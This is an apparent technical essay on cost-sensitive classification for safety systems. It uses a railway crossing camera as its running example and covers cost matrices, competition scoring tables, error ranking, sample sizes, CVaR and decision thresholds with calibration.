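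Comparing trade-off answers with each other can also reveal inconsistencies. Suppose the panel considers person → clear 10 times as bad as person → animal, and person → animal 100 times as bad as a needless stop. Person → clear should then be 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. If the panel answers 5,000 when asked for that ratio directly, at least one of the three answers has to change.

Experts know what happens after an error, but they aren't necessarily the people it harms. The railway could put the same trade-off to passengers, motorists who use the crossing and families living beside it. A hospital could ask patients how many needless biopsies they would accept for one more cancer found. The railway's groups will probably disagree, since passengers bear most of the delays and the families most of the danger. Averaging everyone's answers would hide that disagreement, so it's better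 to record each group's answer separately and see whether the difference affects any decision.

### The objection that costs put a price on lives

Many people will think it wrong to weigh minutes of life against minutes spent in a stationary train. Chan and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2019 in work on semantic segmentation, where a classifier labels every pixel of an image such as a street scene. A cost matrix assigns a value to lives, and engineers usually set that value in a file that passengers and pedestrians don't see.

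Leaving out a cost matrix still sets a cost for each error. Picking the most probable label, like judging a classifier by accuracy alone, gives every error the same cost, without anyone having to state or defend that assumption.

This reply is right that any rule for choosing labels weighs lives against delays, so the railway can't avoid making that tradeoff. If anything, this strengthens the case for involving people other than engineers, because the choice can be made without anyone noticing. The railway can publish a written matrix, and a resident who disagrees can point to a particular cell.

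The crossing is also an easy case because most of its false alarms only cause delays. In a car, needless braking can injure people too, so setting the cost matrix means weighing some people's safety against other people's. Asking only the car's owners about this trade-off would leave out the pedestrians.

Developers don't have to assign a higher cost to missing one person than another, even when the classifier puts them in different classes. For example, a car can predict movement using the separate class for children that Mori and colleagues propose, while the cost matrix gives a missed child and a missed adult the same cost.

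### Changes that leave every decision the same

Some disagreements about costs don't matter at all. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an event belongs to class *i*. The expected cost of choosing label *j* is $L_j = \sum_i p_i c_{ij}$. Now multiply every cost by a positive constant *k*, or add a constant $a_i$ to every cost in the row for true class *i*:

$$\sum_i p_i \,(k\,c_{ij}) = k\,L_j$$

$$\sum_i p_i \,(c_{ij} + a_i) = L_j + \sum_i p_i a_i$$

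The first change multiplies every label's expected cost by the same factor. The second adds the same amount to every label's expected cost, because the last sum doesn't depend on *j*. In both cases, the same label still has the lowest expected cost.

The row constant is useful because correct labels have costs too. Stopping for a person who is on the crossing delays the train just as a needless stop does. The railway could add 10 to every cost in the person row, making the row 10, 10, 1,010 and 10,010, and every train would behave as before. A panel can therefore leave correct labels at zero and estimate only how much worse each wrong label is than the right one.

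The extra 10 does change the expected cost, though. It rises from 6.164 to 6.564 per event, and the cost of stopping every time rises from 8.5 to 8.9. Published figures are therefore comparable only if they treat correct labels in the same way.

Two similar-looking changes do affect decisions. Adding 10 to every cost in the *column* for person raises the cost of choosing that label whatever the true class is, so the classifier will choose it less often. Scaling the rows separately is worse. If a programmer divides each row by its largest entry, person → clear and clear → person both become 1, which removes the thousandfold difference between them.

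### Cost tables from public competitions

Competitions in image recognition and medicine have published some of the clearest cost tables, because contestants need to know how the organisers will score them. Two of these competitions, SnakeCLEF and FungiCLEF, ask for the species of a snake or a mushroom in photographs. Their 2024 editions used these costs for a wrong species:

| Confusion | SnakeCLEF | FungiCLEF |
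|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous → harmless | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless → dangerous | 2 | 1 |
| Dangerous → another dangerous species | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless → another harmless species | 1 | 0 |

By these figures, mistaking a venomous snake for a harmless one is 2.5 times as bad as the reverse, while mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is 100 times as bad as the reverse. Either mistake could kill someone, so the 40-fold gap between the ratios is hard to explain by the difference between snakes and mushrooms.

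ImageCLEF, which hosts the snake competition, explains that the organisers chose the costs by assuming that one antivenom works against every venomous bite and does no harm to a healthy person. Confusing two venomous species would then lead to the same treatment, so it should cost nothing, like person → vehicle at the crossing, unless somebody needs to know the species for another purpose. But the table gives it a cost of 2. In practice the assumption fails, and *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024* (Picek, Hrúz and Durso, 2024) mentions getting patients the correct antivenom as one reason to identify species. If the wrong antivenom doesn't work, mistaking one venomous species for another could be nearly as bad as a miss.

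The organisers chose the costs to illustrate that a miss is worse. They say that practical costs would depend on what happens after the recognition, including the health risks of the venom and the price of the antivenom.

A second SnakeCLEF score combines several error rates, but published versions differ on the weights. Picek and colleagues give a weight of 5 to mistaking a venomous species for a harmless one and 2 to mistaking it for another venomous species. ImageCLEF's page reverses these weights. A team that tuned its model to the page would have put most of its effort into the wrong confusion, the one between venomous species.

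ImageCLEF's competition page and *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024) both give FungiCLEF's costs as 100 and 1 without deriving them. The pair has since become a convention, and *FungiTastic* (Picek, 2025) reuses it for a larger benchmark. Keeping the same costs makes results comparable from year to year, but a developer of a mushroom app shouldn't treat them as an estimate of harm.

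The choice of costs affected who won. FungiCLEF ranked its seven teams by plain error rate, by the poisoning costs and by the sum of the two, and each ranking had a different winner. The team with the lowest poisoning cost was fifth by plain error rate. Teams could enter a different model for each ranking, so the rankings differ partly because of what each team chose to optimise.

In the 2020 PhysioNet Challenge, contestants had to identify heart abnormalities from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The organisers based the score for each confusion on a panel of cardiologists' judgments of how similar the two diagnoses were in treatment and risk. A wrong diagnosis earned partial credit if it would lead to similar treatment or a similar outcome (*New Challenge scoring function*, 2020).

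This matrix holds rewards instead of costs, with predicted classes as rows. To convert it, a developer swaps rows and columns and subtracts each reward from the reward for a correct diagnosis. Some confusions then have a cost of zero. According to the documentation of torch_ecg, a software library for ECG recordings, the matrix treats the two diagnoses in each of three pairs as the same. One pair is premature ventricular contractions and ventricular premature beats, two names for the same kind of extra heartbeat.

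The organisers rescaled the total so that a perfect classifier gets 1 and one that always answers "normal" gets 0. When a contestant questioned this on the competition's forum, an organiser who signs as Matt replied that the scale doesn't affect the ranking. This holds for a fixed set of recordings, because rescaling multiplies every total by the same positive factor and adds the same constant. The weights in the matrix do affect the ranking. The organisers say their weights generally reflect the outcomes that matter, but don't claim they are optimal.

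Setting costs by asking cardiologists about treatment is better than choosing round numbers, because the costs then reflect what a doctor does with the diagnosis. It also makes the matrix depend on current practice. If a new drug worked for only one of two conditions that used to share a treatment, the cost of confusing them would rise even though the classifier hadn't changed.

### How wrong can a cost be?

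Even a careful panel may be off by a factor of ten, so the developers should find out what would change if it were. At the crossing, the most contentious number is the cost of person → clear. Here is what happens when it varies from 1,000 to 100,000 and every other cost stays the same:

| Cost of person → clear | Its share of expected cost, per event | Its place among the confusions | Total expected cost per event | Compared with stopping every time (8.5) |
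|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | Third | 2.564 | 0.30 |
| 2,500 | 1 | Joint first | 3.164 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 4 | First | 6.164 | 0.73 |
| 100,000 | 40 | First | 42.164 | 4.96 |

At a cost of 1,000, person → clear ranks below vehicle → clear, which contributes 1 per event, and person → animal, which contributes 0.8. Person → clear ranks first at any cost above 2,500. The other confusions keep their order because their costs don't change.

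The low end of the range is hard to defend. At 1,000, hitting a person at full speed would be no worse than the matrix's figure for a train that has slowed down, and only a fifth as bad as hitting a vehicle at full speed. Anyone who accepts that a person is at least as vulnerable as a vehicle, and that 5,000 is right for vehicle → clear, has to put person → clear at 5,000 or more. The panel can then disagree by a factor of 20, from 5,000 to 100,000, and person → clear still deserves attention first.

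The conclusion that the classifier in its present form does less harm than stopping every train is much less secure, because it reverses above a cost of 15,840, which is less than 60% above the chosen value. If the railway wants to use the matrix to decide whether the camera is worth having, the panel needs to estimate the cost more precisely, or the developers need to reduce the misses until the answer no longer depends on it.

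The confusion rate is uncertain too. At its upper limit of about 3% and a cost of 10,000, person → clear would add 12 to the expected cost per event, which is more than the total cost of stopping every time. Collecting more test images of people may therefore be more useful than further discussion of the cost.

### A pole with too low a damage score

A wrong cost can also directly cause a collision. On 21 May 2024, an automated Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Nobody was hurt, but the car was damaged.

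Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with NHTSA, lists four conditions, all required for such a collision with a pole. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface the car could drive on. The perception system had given the pole a low damage score. The pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around.

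Waymo's report doesn't define the damage score, but the score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, it works like a cost that the car assigns while driving. The car could have recognised the pole correctly and still hit it because the score was too low.

The other conditions help explain how a score like this can go unnoticed. Wherever the map had a road edge in front of a pole, the car would have avoided the pole regardless of its score. The car could therefore have passed every test of pole avoidance on well-mapped streets. The recall covered 672 vehicles with software and maps going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for two years before the collision in Phoenix.

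Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects, and added the missing road edges to its maps. All affected cars had both changes by 6 June, so if the software responds wrongly to another pole, the map should still keep the car away from it.

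## Ranking the class pairs

Once every confusion has a cost, the railway can rank the crossing's class pairs and decide which to work on. The simplest ranking is by count. Clear → animal leads it with 140 errors, followed by animal → clear with 60 and clear → person with 40. Multiplying each count by the cost of the confusion gives a very different order:

| Class pair | Errors | Cost of one error | Total cost | Share of cost |
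|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person → clear | 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 64.9% |
| Vehicle → clear | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 16.2% |
| Person → animal | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 13.0% |
| Vehicle → animal | 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 2.4% |
| Animal → clear | 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 1.9% |
| Clear → person | 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.6% |
| Clear → vehicle | 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.3% |
| Animal → person | 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.2% |
| Clear → animal | 140 | 1 | 140 | 0.2% |
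| Animal → vehicle | 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.1% |
| Person → vehicle | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Vehicle → person | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **All pairs** | **335** | | **61,640** | |

The top three pairs account for only 14 of the 335 errors but 94% of the total harm. Eliminating them would raise accuracy by just 0.14 percentage points. Eliminating clear → animal errors would raise accuracy from 96.65% to 98.05% but reduce the total harm by only 0.2%.

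### How certain is the order?

The costliest errors at the crossing are also among the rarest, so the counts that matter most are the least reliable. Four misses in 400 people give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.5% for the true rate of person → clear. If the true rate were above 2.5%, a test of this size would turn up four misses or fewer less than about 2.5% of the time. Here are the intervals for the five costliest pairs, with the costs they imply for 10,000 events:

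| Class pair | Observed | 95% interval for the rate | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person → clear | 4 of 400 | 0.3% to 2.5% | 11,000 to 102,000 |
| Vehicle → clear | 2 of 600 | 0.04% to 1.2% | 1,200 to 36,000 |
| Person → animal | 8 of 400 | 0.9% to 3.9% | 3,500 to 16,000 |
| Vehicle → animal | 3 of 600 | 0.1% to 1.5% | 310 to 4,400 |
| Animal → clear | 60 of 1,000 | 4.6% to 7.7% | 920 to 1,500 |

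The order of the top three is uncertain because their ranges overlap. But animal → clear almost certainly causes far less harm than person → clear, however the railway interprets the table. The railway would therefore learn very little from more test images of animals, while more images of people and vehicles could change its priorities.

Now suppose the classifier had missed none of the 400 people. Person → clear would have an observed cost of zero and drop to the bottom of the ranking, level with the harmless person → vehicle. The classifier might only have been lucky, though. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent examples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

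$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. For 400 people, the upper limit is 0.75%, which would mean three misses with a total cost of 30,000. If the railway ranked every pair by its upper limit, person → clear would still come second, behind vehicle → clear.

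The rule applies only to the kinds of cases included in the test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who finds no side effects ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and in how many patients. At the crossing, testing the classifier on 400 upright adults in daylight would not show how it handles a child at night.

### How many examples are enough?

To show with 95% confidence that person → clear happens less than 0.1% of the time, the railway needs about 3,000 examples of people with no misses. People account for 4% of events, so collecting that many would take around 75,000 events. If the classifier misses one person, the railway needs about 4,700 examples.

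Even a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires no misses among 3,000 people. To give it an 80% chance, the railway would need to test it on roughly 19,500 people and could then allow up to 12 misses. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) plans tests of car perception this way, choosing the smallest sample that gives a system below the limit at least an 80% chance of passing.

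Video seems to offer a cheap way to reach 3,000, because filming 100 people for 30 frames each produces that many images. The trouble is that a dark coat against a dark background is still there in the next frame, just like the reflective car that Salay and colleagues describe. A standard correction for *m* frames per person is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in frames of the same person. With 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth about 194 independent ones. No misses would then show only that the rate is below about 1.5%. This is why the example counts events at the crossing instead of frames, although even events aren't fully independent if the same person walks across every morning.

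Testing alone can't establish much lower rates. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates how many frames it would take to show that a car perceives its surroundings better than a human driver. Even for three subsystems whose failures correlate at only 0.01, the estimate starts at about 1.5 billion frames.

### Empty cells when there are many classes

With four classes, the developers can examine every empty cell. With 1,000 classes and 50 test images of each, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% for the rate of each wrong label that never appeared. A class can have up to 999 such labels, and their rates can't all be near 6%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a milder form of this problem in drug safety, where the rule can make unseen side effects look more common than they are. The developers can avoid the problem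 by grouping the wrong labels that lead to the same harm and calculating one limit for the group.

They can also look for pairs that the classifier is likely to confuse but hasn't confused yet. In *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving*, Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg did this for a network that recognises 43 traffic signs. They collected the raw scores that the network gave to each sign's training images, then measured how far the scores for different signs overlapped. They took a large overlap between two signs to mean that the network might confuse them.

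Agarwal and colleagues ranked all 1,806 pairs by overlap and then tested the network on 10,000 images. It made 388 errors, so at least 1,418 of the pairs had none. The quarter of pairs with the most overlap contained 284 of the errors, or 73%, and the quarter with the least contained one. When they changed the brightness or contrast of the images or added blur or noise, the top quarter's share of the errors stayed between 71% and 76%.

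Errors on pairs in the top quarter were also harder to catch. Agarwal and colleagues added a second set of networks to check the shape and colour of each sign, and withheld the answer if the two sets disagreed. This stopped 94% of the errors on pairs with moderate overlap but only 79% of those on pairs in the top quarter, presumably because the networks tend to confuse the same signs.

The overlap score does not measure harm and, like the tree distance between traffic classes, ignores the direction of the error. It is best used to decide which pairs with harmful confusions need more test images. Such a pair should stay on the list even if its score is low, because 104 of the 388 errors fell outside the top quarter.

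### Average, worst case and the tail between them

The ranking so far uses average cost, which lets many small harms outweigh one large one. Some people will object that a railway should rank pairs by the worst that can happen, using only the cost of one error and ignoring its frequency. At the crossing, this worst-case ranking puts the top five pairs in the same order. But it would keep person → clear in first place even if the developers reduced it to one miss in a century, so they couldn't use it to tell when they can move on to the next pair.

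Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It's the mean cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10% or the worst 0.1%. Sort the costs from highest to lowest, and let $q_k$ be the share of events with cost $c_k$. If the tail is a share $\varepsilon$ of all events and the *v* highest costs fit completely inside it, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{v} q_k c_k + \left(\varepsilon - \sum_{k=1}^{v} q_k\right)c_{v+1}\right]$$

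The last term fills up the rest of the tail with part of the next group. For the worst 0.1% at the crossing, or ten events in 10,000, the tail holds the four people labelled clear, the two vehicles labelled clear and four of the eight people labelled animal:

$$\frac{0.0004 \times 10{,}000 + 0.0002 \times 5{,}000 + 0.0004 \times 1{,}000}{0.001} = 5{,}400$$

The choice of tail matters a lot:

| Tail | Events in it | CVaR | Person → clear's share |
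|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All events (the average) | 10,000 | 6.164 | 65% |
| Worst 10% | 1,000 | 61.64 | 65% |
| Worst 0.1% | 10 | 5,400 | 74% |
| Worst 0.04% | 4 | 10,000 | 100% |

Ranking the class pairs by the worst 10% of events gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the average. Only 335 events are errors, so the worst 1,000 include all of them, and the rest are correct labels with zero loss.

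The measures can also rank the pairs differently. Suppose retraining leaves one person → clear error and 20 person → animal errors, while everything else stays the same. By average cost, person → animal now ranks first, with 20,000 against 10,000. But the worst 0.1% includes only seven of those 20 errors, so by that measure person → animal drops to third, behind person → clear and vehicle → clear.

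Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, use CVaR to choose labels for traffic signs. They simulated a car approaching ten types of German sign, with images that became sharper and less noisy as the car got closer. Their cost matrix, in thousands of euros, draws on estimates of fines and vehicle damage. For each possible label, they calculated the mean cost of the worst 10% of outcomes, then chose the label with the lowest mean.

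When the image was poor, this method often chose the construction sign, because the car responds to it by slowing down and driving carefully. Liu and colleagues report that the car took the right action nearly 20% more often than when it acted on the most probable label. They didn't compare CVaR with choosing the label of lowest expected cost, so the improvement might come from using costs at all.

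Average cost is the better default for ranking pairs. The cost matrix already makes a fatal error 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, and CVaR gives the fatal error extra weight. That extra weight is reasonable if one accident could close the line for good, but the panel could also include the closure in the cost, where everyone can see it.

### Why multiplying levels goes wrong

Many organisations rank risks by multiplying a severity level by a frequency level. Suppose the railway uses levels from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) for both. Person → clear has severity 5 and frequency 1, so it scores 5. Clear → animal also scores 5, with severity 1 and frequency 5, although the costs of the two confusions are 40,000 and 140 respectively. Animal → clear might get severity 2 and frequency 4, and its score of 8 would rank it above both.

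Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example in which ordinal scores rank two oil leaks in the wrong order. A car leaks half a litre a week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4, so the car looks worse. By his estimate, the car leaks about 100 litres a year and the plane 200. But half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the scores are even more misleading than he suggests.

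Multiplying the levels fails here because each level usually stands for a multiple of the one below it. If each step in severity means ten times the harm and each step in frequency means ten times as many errors, the logarithms of harm and frequency go up by one with each step. Multiplying two quantities means adding their logarithms, so the railway should add the levels. The sum for person → clear is log 10,000 + log 4 ≈ 4.6, and for clear → animal it's log 1 + log 140 ≈ 2.1. The difference of 2.5 corresponds to a factor of almost 300, which matches the ratio of the costs. Addition only works if the steps are equal, and even then it can't separate two pairs on the same level.

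Rankings of this kind do worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Krisper notes that they can then be worse than random, a result he credits to the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. A well-built safety classifier is likely to have this pattern, because its developers have worked hardest on the severe errors.

Some people who know the method's faults still use it. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns proton therapy for cancer, multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and detection, but acknowledges that the multiplication lacks formal validity and that the product isn't reliable for setting priorities. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined the problem using risks from tainted blood, accept that such tables can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. That's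 a fair use, but the railway has counts and costs and can multiply those directly.

### When someone chooses the error

Counts from ordinary operation are a reliable guide only if errors happen by accident. Suppose someone wants a train to hit a van and tries painted tarpaulins until the camera labels the van clear. Vehicle → clear happened in only 0.3% of ordinary cases, but once the saboteur finds a tarpaulin that works, it could happen every time. An attacker may also look for a harmful confusion that the railway has neglected because it was rare.

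Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warns that using this type of formula to protect US infrastructure against terrorism can misdirect spending. The threat isn't a fixed number if the attacker responds to the defences.

A more useful measure is how much the attacker has to change the input. Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, define a region around an input within which no change can produce one particular wrong label. The size of the largest such region measures how well the classifier resists that confusion for that input, and developers can enlarge the region for the pairs they choose. For deliberate errors, the railway should therefore rank pairs by how serious the error would be and how small a change can cause it. The observed count should not affect this ranking, so a pair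 with no errors in 10,000 events can still be at the top.

### The largest risk isn't always the best investment

A ranking by total cost shows where the harm is, but the developers also need to know how much of it they can remove and how much work that takes. The useful quantity is avoidable cost per unit of effort. Suppose they are considering three measures, each of which would halve one confusion:

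| Measure | Pair it halves | Cost avoided per 10,000 events | Days of work | Cost avoided per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Thermal camera | Person → clear | 20,000 | 40 | 500 |
| More training images of vehicles | Vehicle → clear | 5,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| More training images of animals | Animal → clear | 600 | 3 | 200 |

The thermal camera removes the most harm in total, but the vehicle images remove twice as much per day of work. Halving animal → clear errors removes so little harm that the animal images would have to take less than 1.2 days to beat the camera's harm reduction per day.

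*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) tested this idea in simulations. Ranking by the size of the risk achieved as little as 60% of the largest risk reduction possible for the budget. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with very small budgets. The simulated risks were spread evenly over a range, whereas the crossing's risks differ by a factor of hundreds, so ranking by size would probably do better than 60% there.

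The crossing example shows the exception for small budgets. If the developers have 40 days and start with the option that saves the most per day, they will spend five days on vehicle images and have too few left for the camera. They can still add the animal images, for a total saving of 5,600, but the camera alone would have saved 20,000. With 45 days, they can have both the camera and the vehicle images and save 25,000.

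### Which confusions can more data fix?

The halvings in the table are assumptions, and for training images they are risky ones. More images help only if the classifier makes the mistake because it hasn't learned enough. Huang and Mayer (2026), in *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, separate four causes of confusion in software that recognises types of aircraft from above:

- The classifier has seen too few examples of a type. It never labelled any aircraft in the test as an ARJ21, a small regional jet.
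- It has enough examples of two types but hasn't learned the boundary between them. It confused the A220 and the A350, although they differ greatly in size.
- Two types are almost the same size, like the A330 and the Boeing 787. More images can't change that, although finer details might still tell them apart.
- One label covers several variants, like the shorter and longer versions of the A330, which makes the type hard to pin down.

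To test the first cause, Huang and Mayer showed the classifier the 27 training images containing an ARJ21 about ten times as often. On new images, the ARJ21's detection score rose from 0 to 0.139 out of 1. The Boeing 777 had the same problem but got no extra training, and the classifier still never predicted it. This is good evidence that the shortage was the cause, though the score is still low and the experiment repeated old images instead of adding new ones. Their measure of the shortage also tracked the number of training examples almost perfectly, so developers can probably count examples instead.

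The evidence on learning a boundary is weaker. Huang and Mayer repeated 50 images on which slightly different versions of the classifier disagreed about the A220 and the A350. The disagreement fell by 53% and the A350's score on new images rose from 0.582 to 0.619, but the A220's fell by 0.041. They acknowledge that the classifier may simply have started to favour the A350. In a safety application, such a shift could reduce one confusion but increase the reverse, which might be less harmful or much more harmful.

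Splitting the A330 into its two versions made almost no difference. Even with the best dividing line, sorting the aircraft by size measured from the images would put about 26% of them in the wrong version, so this test couldn't show much either way.

At the crossing, the developers could start by looking at the four images of people labelled "clear". If all four show people in wheelchairs, and the training set has hardly any such images, adding more is the obvious remedy. If fog hides the people so well that a human can't see them either, more images from the same camera wouldn't help. A thermal camera might, because it captures information the first camera doesn't.

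Measures can also overlap or fail together. If the thermal camera also halved vehicle → clear, the extra vehicle images would then save 2,500 instead of 5,000. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list doesn't make the best use of a budget when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated. Two devices that detect people by their body heat might both be near the top of the railway's list, and both could fail when the ground is as warm as the people. Buying one of them and a laser scanner would be safer, even if the scanner ranks lower.

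## Applying the costs when the classifier decides

Adding a thermal camera or new training images takes days or weeks. The railway can apply the costs much sooner, because the classifier already produces a probability for every label and only the last step, which turns those probabilities into one label, has to change. If the panel later revises a cost, the classifier doesn't need retraining. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) adds that this approach suits developers who can use a model but can't alter it, for example because another company runs it.

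### The minimum-expected-cost rule

Suppose the camera triggers and the classifier gives 1% to person, 4% to animal, 95% to clear and nothing to vehicle. Weighting the crossing's costs by these probabilities gives the expected cost of each label:

$$L_{\text{clear}} = 0.01 \times 10{,}000 + 0.04 \times 20 = 100.8$$

$$L_{\text{animal}} = 0.01 \times 1{,}000 + 0.95 \times 1 = 10.95$$

$$L_{\text{person}} = 0.04 \times 5 + 0.95 \times 10 = 9.7$$

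The minimum-expected-cost rule picks the label with the lowest total. Here that is person, so the train stops even though the crossing is almost certainly clear. (Vehicle also costs 9.7, but it doesn't matter how the software breaks the tie because both labels stop the train.)

Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. A label chosen this way represents an action, not a belief about what is there. If the crossing's log records this event as a person, anyone who later counts people in the log will get far too many, so the log should also keep the probabilities.

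If a label costs at least as much as another label whatever the true class is, the rule never has a reason to pick it. Elkan credits this observation to Margineantu. Suppose the panel decided that slowing a train was as bad as stopping it, and gave the animal label a cost of 5 when an animal is there and 10 when the crossing is clear. Stopping would then be at least as good in every case, so the rule would never choose to slow a train. When a label can never be picked, the panel may have made a mistake.

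### The threshold for two classes

When only two classes are possible, the rule reduces to a threshold. Let *p* be the probability of a person, and let the crossing otherwise be clear. Letting the train pass has an expected cost of 10,000*p*, and stopping it has an expected cost of 10(1 − *p*). Stopping is cheaper when

$$10(1-p) < 10{,}000\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{10}{10 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.1\%$$

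In general, the threshold for the dangerous class is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50%, which means choosing the more probable label. When misses are much worse than false alarms, it is roughly the false-alarm cost divided by the miss cost. The panel's range of 5,000 to 100,000 for person → clear therefore puts the threshold between 0.2% and 0.01%, which is low enough to stop many trains unnecessarily.

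The train can also slow down, as it does when the classifier outputs the animal label. With a 0.1% chance of a person, stopping and passing at full speed each cost about 10, but slowing costs only 2. If all three actions are available and only person and clear are possible, the train should pass at full speed when the chance of a person is below 0.011%, slow down between 0.011% and 0.89%, and stop above that. The 0.1% threshold is right only if the train must either stop or pass at full speed.

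### Three or more classes

The probabilities of three classes add up to one, so each event can be plotted as a point in a triangle. A corner means certainty about one class, and the centre means that all three are equally likely. Picking the most probable label divides the triangle into three equal regions that meet in the centre. Costs move the boundaries, which stay straight because every expected cost is a weighted sum of the probabilities. Hartnett and colleagues show that the regions expand for classes that are costly to miss.

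In their example, missing class 3 costs 10, wrongly predicting class 3 costs 3, and confusing classes 1 and 2 costs 1. With these costs, the three regions meet where class 3 has a probability of only 20%, and the region for class 3 grows from a third of the triangle to about 62%.

The crossing's costs are far more lopsided. In the triangle for person, animal and clear, the classifier chooses clear only in a tiny region at the clear corner, where the probability of a person is below 0.011% and that of an animal is below 4.8%. This region covers about one part in 190,000 of the triangle's area. Trains can still pass often, because a good classifier places most clear events very near that corner. With four classes, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the same reasoning applies.

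### The RAND experiment

Hartnett and colleagues, who worked at the RAND Corporation, tested the rule in 2019 on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They called 100 of its 1,000 classes sensitive and the other 900 insensitive, and set these costs:

| Confusion | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Insensitive → another insensitive class | 1 |
| Sensitive → another sensitive class | 2 |
| Insensitive → sensitive | 5 |
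| Sensitive → insensitive | 200 |

They then used three existing networks to label 50,000 undisturbed images, once by picking the most probable label and once by picking the one with the lowest expected cost:

| Network | Accuracy, most probable label | Accuracy, lowest cost | Average cost, most probable label | Average cost, lowest cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNeXt-101 | 68.3% | 61.2% | 6.47 | 2.38 |
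| ResNet-152 Denoise | 65.3% | 58.5% | 7.22 | 2.68 |
| ResNet-152 Baseline | 62.3% | 55.7% | 7.73 | 2.91 |

The average cost fell by more than 60% for every network, and accuracy fell by about seven percentage points. The networks were the same in both cases.

The size of this gain is specific to the experiment. Hartnett and colleagues chose the costs mostly arbitrarily, so that the effect would be noticeable. They also assigned classes to the two groups at random, to avoid putting similar classes together. In a hospital, malignant tumours may well resemble each other, so a classifier uncertain between two malignant types would still give most of its probability to malignant ones. With random groups, most classes that resemble a sensitive class are insensitive, which probably makes the high-cost confusion more common than it would be in practice.

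### Small probabilities have to be right

The rule can choose the wrong action if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose the train can only stop or pass, and the classifier assigns a 0.05% probability to "person" for each event in a group, but people are present in 0.5% of those events. The train passes because 0.05% is below the threshold of 0.1%. The true expected cost of passing is 50 per event, while stopping would have cost about 10.

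An error of 30 percentage points can do less damage than this error of less than half a point. If the classifier gives person 60% when the true figure is 90%, the train stops either way. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that for two classes, a wrong probability costs something only if it changes the decision. If *q* is the true frequency and *p\** is the threshold, the added cost is

$$(c_{\text{miss}} + c_{\text{false alarm}}) \times |q - p^*|$$

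and otherwise it's zero. In the example, 10,010 × 0.004 gives the same difference of about 40.

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, is poor at finding such errors. It sorts predictions into groups by their stated probability and averages the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that when the probabilities are small, the gaps look small even if the probabilities are wrong by a large factor. The standard version also covers only the most probable class. For the group of events above, it would compare the 99.95% probability the classifier gave to "clear" with the 99.5% of cases in which that was right, a result most developers would consider excellent.

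*Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) found that two of the models tested were overconfident at low probabilities and underconfident at high ones, while two others were underconfident throughout. Calibration is harder to judge for rare classes. Predictions for rarer species surprisingly seemed better calibrated, but according to the paper, the measures can be unstable when a species has few recordings. Small probabilities may also have made these predictions look better calibrated than they were.

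Checking the crossing's threshold directly would take a lot of data. If the classifier assigns a 0.1% chance of a person to each of 10,000 events, about ten of them should involve a person. If the railway finds exactly ten, the 95% interval for the true rate is still 0.05% to 0.18%, which extends to both sides of the threshold.

### Correcting the probabilities

Once the developers know how often people are present at each stated probability, they can either correct the probabilities or move the threshold. If people are present in 0.1% of the events to which the classifier assigns a probability of 0.01%, the developers can set trains to stop at a stated 0.01%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that both remedies lead to the same decisions as long as the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Correcting the probabilities works even when that condition fails.

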